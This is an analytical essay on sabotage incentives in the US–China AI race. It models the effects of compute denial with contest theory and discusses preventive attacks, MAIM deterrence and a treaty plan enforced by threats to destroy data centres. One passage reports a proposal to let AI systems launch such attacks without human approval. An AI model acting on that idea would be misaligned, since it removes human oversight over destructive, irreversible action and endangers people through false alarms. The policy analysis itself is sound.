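Saboteurs who can choose their victim tend to pick the strongest rival. Suppose the leader in a three-way lottery contest has a unit cost of 1 and two laggards each have a unit cost of 1.5. Either laggard would gain about 19% of the prize's value by knocking out the leader, but only about 10% by knocking out the other laggard. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, finds that employees competing for a promotion attack their more able colleagues more. Münster (2007), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, finds that contestants target their most dangerous rival, which evens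 out everyone's chances. Sabotage of this kind would undo a wide lead.

With only two contestants, the weaker one may still do more of the sabotage, because it gains less from honest effort. Deutscher and colleagues found this pattern in German professional football. Chip controls could similarly make sabotage more attractive to a Chinese laboratory by leaving it with money it cannot turn into progress.

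Other evidence from sport suggests that a wide gap discourages sabotage. In British horse racing, Brown and Chowdhury found that riders interfered with one another more in races where the better horses carried extra weight to even up the field. In Spanish football, Corral and colleagues found that referees usually sent off fewer players when one team was further ahead. But states can choose anything from minor harassment to war, a much wider range than the fouls available to a footballer.

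### What slowing the leader is worth

In the lottery contest, suppose both racers have a stake of 100 and the leader's unit cost is 1. If the laggard's unit cost is k, its expected gain after paying for its own effort is:

100 / (1 + k)²

The laggard's payoff is 25 at parity, 11.1 when its cost is double the leader's, and 2.8 when its cost is five times the leader's. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the laggard can get back to 25 by raising the leader's costs to match its own. Doing so would be worth up to 13.9 to the laggard after its costs double and up to 22.2 after they rise fivefold. More severe denial therefore gives the laggard a stronger incentive to sabotage the leader.

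A wider gap makes minor sabotage less attractive to the laggard but a crippling attack more attractive. The value to the laggard of raising the leader's costs by 1 percent falls from 0.25 at parity to 0.15 if the laggard's costs have doubled and 0.05 if they have risen fivefold.

In the all-pay auction, the laggard's expected gain is zero in all three cases, so it has no incentive to restore parity. Sabotage benefits the laggard only if it raises the leader's unit cost above the laggard's own. If the laggard's unit cost is 2, raising the leader's from 1 to 2 leaves the laggard's expected gain at zero, but raising it to 4 gives the laggard an expected gain of 50.

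How much sabotage to expect depends on how decisive a small lead is. If the developer of the best AI wins everything, a laggard gains nothing from an attack that leaves it behind, so the danger is an attack large enough to put it ahead. If luck and second chances matter a lot, smaller attacks are worthwhile too. The contest argument for a wide lead is strongest in the all-pay auction, where a laggard that only wants to win has the least reason to attempt limited sabotage.

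Sabotage also has opposite effects on the speed of the race in the two models. If a laggard with a unit cost of 2 raises the leader's unit cost to 2 as well, total effort in the lottery contest falls from 33 units to 25, because progress is now harder for the leader. In the all-pay auction, total effort rises from 37.5 to 50, because the race is close again.

So far the laggard has cared only about winning. If it also faces a loser penalty, it can benefit from sabotage that leaves no winner. A laggard that would otherwise be sure to lose and suffer a penalty of 100 would give up as much as 100 to stop the leader's project, even if this brought its own victory no closer. This applies more to states than to companies, because states may fear for their survival when a rival has better technology, and companies rarely do.

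### The cost of attack and defence

Sabotage and defending against it produce no progress, but any count of the resources a race uses should include both. The leader has even more at stake than the laggard. The leader would lose 19.4 from a return to parity if the laggard's costs have doubled, and 44.4 if they have risen fivefold.

Suppose that before the race begins, the laggard spends money on an attack and the leader spends money on defence. Whichever spends more wins this preliminary fight, so it is an all-pay auction. A successful attack raises the leader's costs to the laggard's level, and the two then race in a lottery contest. The table gives the average results.

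| | No denial or sabotage | Laggard's cost doubled | Laggard's cost multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack succeeds | – | 36% | 25% |
| Spending on attack and defence | 0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Spending on the race | 50 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| Total spending | 50 | 58.3 | 50 |
| Total effort (units of progress) | 50 | 30.4 | 15 |

Without sabotage, denial would have cut total spending to 44 or 28, but the fight over sabotage uses up the whole saving in both cases. Progress still slows, by slightly more than it would have without sabotage, so only someone who cares about waste or peace as well as speed would object to this result. They would have more reason to object because the table leaves out any damage beyond the two racers' AI programmes.

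Konrad finds that sabotage can even increase ordinary effort in lobbying contests. Security measures can also slow the leader directly. If isolated networks and restrictions on staff raised the leader's unit cost by 10 percent while the laggard's stayed at 2, the leader's effort in the lottery contest would fall from 22 units to 21.

### Replies in kind

Compute denial is sabotage under the definition used here, since it aims to reduce a rival's progress. It therefore gives the side that is behind a reason to respond with denial of its own.

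China's strongest means of retaliating is its control of most of the world's refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. At the end of September 2025, Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later, Beijing announced sweeping licensing rules for goods containing Chinese rare earths, including those used to make advanced chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. The deal also covered tariffs and other disputes, but it suggests that a country behind in AI can retaliate hard enough to win some relief.

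China's latest measure applies to AI directly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would restrict the deployment abroad of models that contain the listed technologies, but not access to models over the internet through programming interfaces.

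The state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 14 technologies to a list of banned exports and 26 to a list of restricted ones. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant who points out that export controls are usually not bans. The public had until 15 November to comment.

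It is unclear whether the draft is retaliation. AsiaOne presents it as part of China's competition with Washington, but Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes it as routine and not directed at any specific country. Analysts quoted by Global Times say that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to protect what it has. Whatever China's motive, Washington may respond. China Money Network relays trade expert Wendy Cutler's warning that the United States may soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

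The draft would probably do little to slow American laboratories, which are ahead and do not depend on Chinese AI technology the way Chinese laboratories depend on American chips. If the laggard's unit cost is 2 and its reply raises the leader's unit cost by 5 percent, the reply is worth only 0.7 to the laggard in the lottery contest and barely changes total effort. Rare-earth controls could do much more damage by disrupting chip production, but that would also reduce the supply of Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories smuggle or rent.

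If each side doubled the other's costs, neither would gain an advantage. In the lottery contest, each would again expect a gain of 25, and total effort would be 25 units instead of 50. A tax on both sides' computing power would slow the race just as much and also raise revenue.

### Attacking before the gap grows

A side that expects to fall further behind may prefer to attack now, while it still can. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. Suppose the laggard's costs are double the leader's today, but it expects tighter controls to make them five times as high before the race is decided. It could restore parity for good with an attack that costs 18, including the expected cost of retaliation. The attack would be worth only 13.9 if the laggard's position stayed as it is now, but it is worth 22.2 given the position the laggard expects to be in, which is more than the attack costs.

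The laggard also has to choose when to attack. If the leader's improving defences will raise the cost of the attack to 30 next year, the laggard must attack now or not at all. A government that announces years of steadily tighter controls gives its rival a reason to attack and time to prepare.

Fear alone could produce such an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster and more open race might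 be safer. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.

Mueller lists three kinds of ways to avert an attack: protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Protection is the defence spending already counted. Threats of retaliation are hard to make convincing against covert attacks, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Reassurance could include openness about AI projects or agreements to share technology, but compute denial makes both less likely.

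The leader may also have a preventive motive if it fears losing its lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American policymakers run a simulation to explore when and how they might try to prevent China from building AGI. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting military strikes. A Chinese official who read only that entry would have reason for alarm. The CNAS report also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If both governments believed that, each would have less reason to attack.

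*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. The two sides sabotage each other even when the game repeats, and the prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, and nobody knows how either government would rank the outcomes.

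### Threats that might restrain the leader

The prospect of sabotage can slow a leader even if nobody carries it out. In a model by Gürtler and Münster, contestants hold back in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead and becoming a target. Experiments with three-person contests confirmed that players attacked the leader more than the others and that the prospect of attack reduced early effort.

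*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could build a system of deterrence on this fear. It calls the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent geopolitical advantage, so each would probably threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, with the right stabilising measures, these threats could keep all sides from racing to superintelligence.

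MAIM would slow the race by putting pressure on the leader, which the discouragement effect often fails to slow. Unlike that effect, it does not require the laggard to give up. MAIM could also restrain American laboratories racing one another if Washington responded to the threat of sabotage by limiting them all.

A wide lead makes the leader harder to restrain. Suppose the two sides could stop racing and split the prize of 100 equally. In the lottery contest, a leader with a twofold cost advantage expects to gain only 44 by racing, so it would accept the split without any threat of attack. A leader with a fivefold advantage expects to gain 69, so it would accept only if racing carried at least a 44 percent chance of an attack that erased its cost advantage. With a tenfold advantage, the chance would have to be at least 57 percent.

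The laggard must also know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the deterrence proposal assumes. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem in a version of their model where firms' newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer a firm's capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempted it is to break an understanding that both will go slowly. Openness makes the threat more accurate, but it would also help an attacker choose when to strike.

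MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, accepts in *Refining MAIM* that states will not remain passive, but doubts that this would produce stable deterrence. It objects that no clear line separates tolerable from intolerable AI development, that sabotage may fail to prevent progress, and that enormous stakes and uncertainty would make each side's calculations volatile. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical.

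There is serious doubt that sabotage can prevent progress, because a growing industry soon replaces what it loses. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but doesn't affect new supplies. A year later the country has 2.1 times its original stock instead of three times, a delay of about four months. The government could also give the surviving chips to its best laboratory. If that laboratory had a quarter of the country's chips and an attack destroyed half of the country's total, the laboratory could end up with twice as many as before. An attack on chip production would cause a longer delay but would be a bigger step towards war.

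If attacks cause only short delays, the leader may prefer to risk an attack, or to race ahead before its rival is ready. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a deterrence framework, so it is better to manage the temptation. This supports hotlines, clear warnings and inspections, but it gives no reason to expect that threats alone will restrain a leader.

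### Threats as part of a treaty

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, makes threats of destruction part of a formal agreement in its plan, *AI 2040*. In this scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, explains how the agreement would work. From about 2030, the United States and China would pause progress in AI software but keep building computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop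 sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

The threat has to be very reliable because the plan allows so much computing power to accumulate. Forethought reports estimates by the AI Futures Project that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI could improve itself about 25 times faster than without the plan if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year might take a day, so a few days' delay in detecting or responding to a violation could be fatal.

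Forethought worries most that the injured side would not carry out its threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and the American developers might already have saved their improved models elsewhere. China would also fall further behind. By 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except their protected reserves. It would therefore have to believe that runaway AI was a worse danger than ruining its own economy and losing that ground. Forethought suggests letting AI systems launch the attack without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

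Plan A needs a narrow gap between the United States and China, and compute denial would prevent that. Under the plan, China would nearly catch up in computing power, and all new algorithms would be public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives this as a reason for China to accept, since China is currently losing and an enforced tie would be an improvement. An American government intent on widening its lead would see it as a reason to refuse. Forethought shares some of that concern, because if the agreement broke down and nobody carried out the threats, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today.
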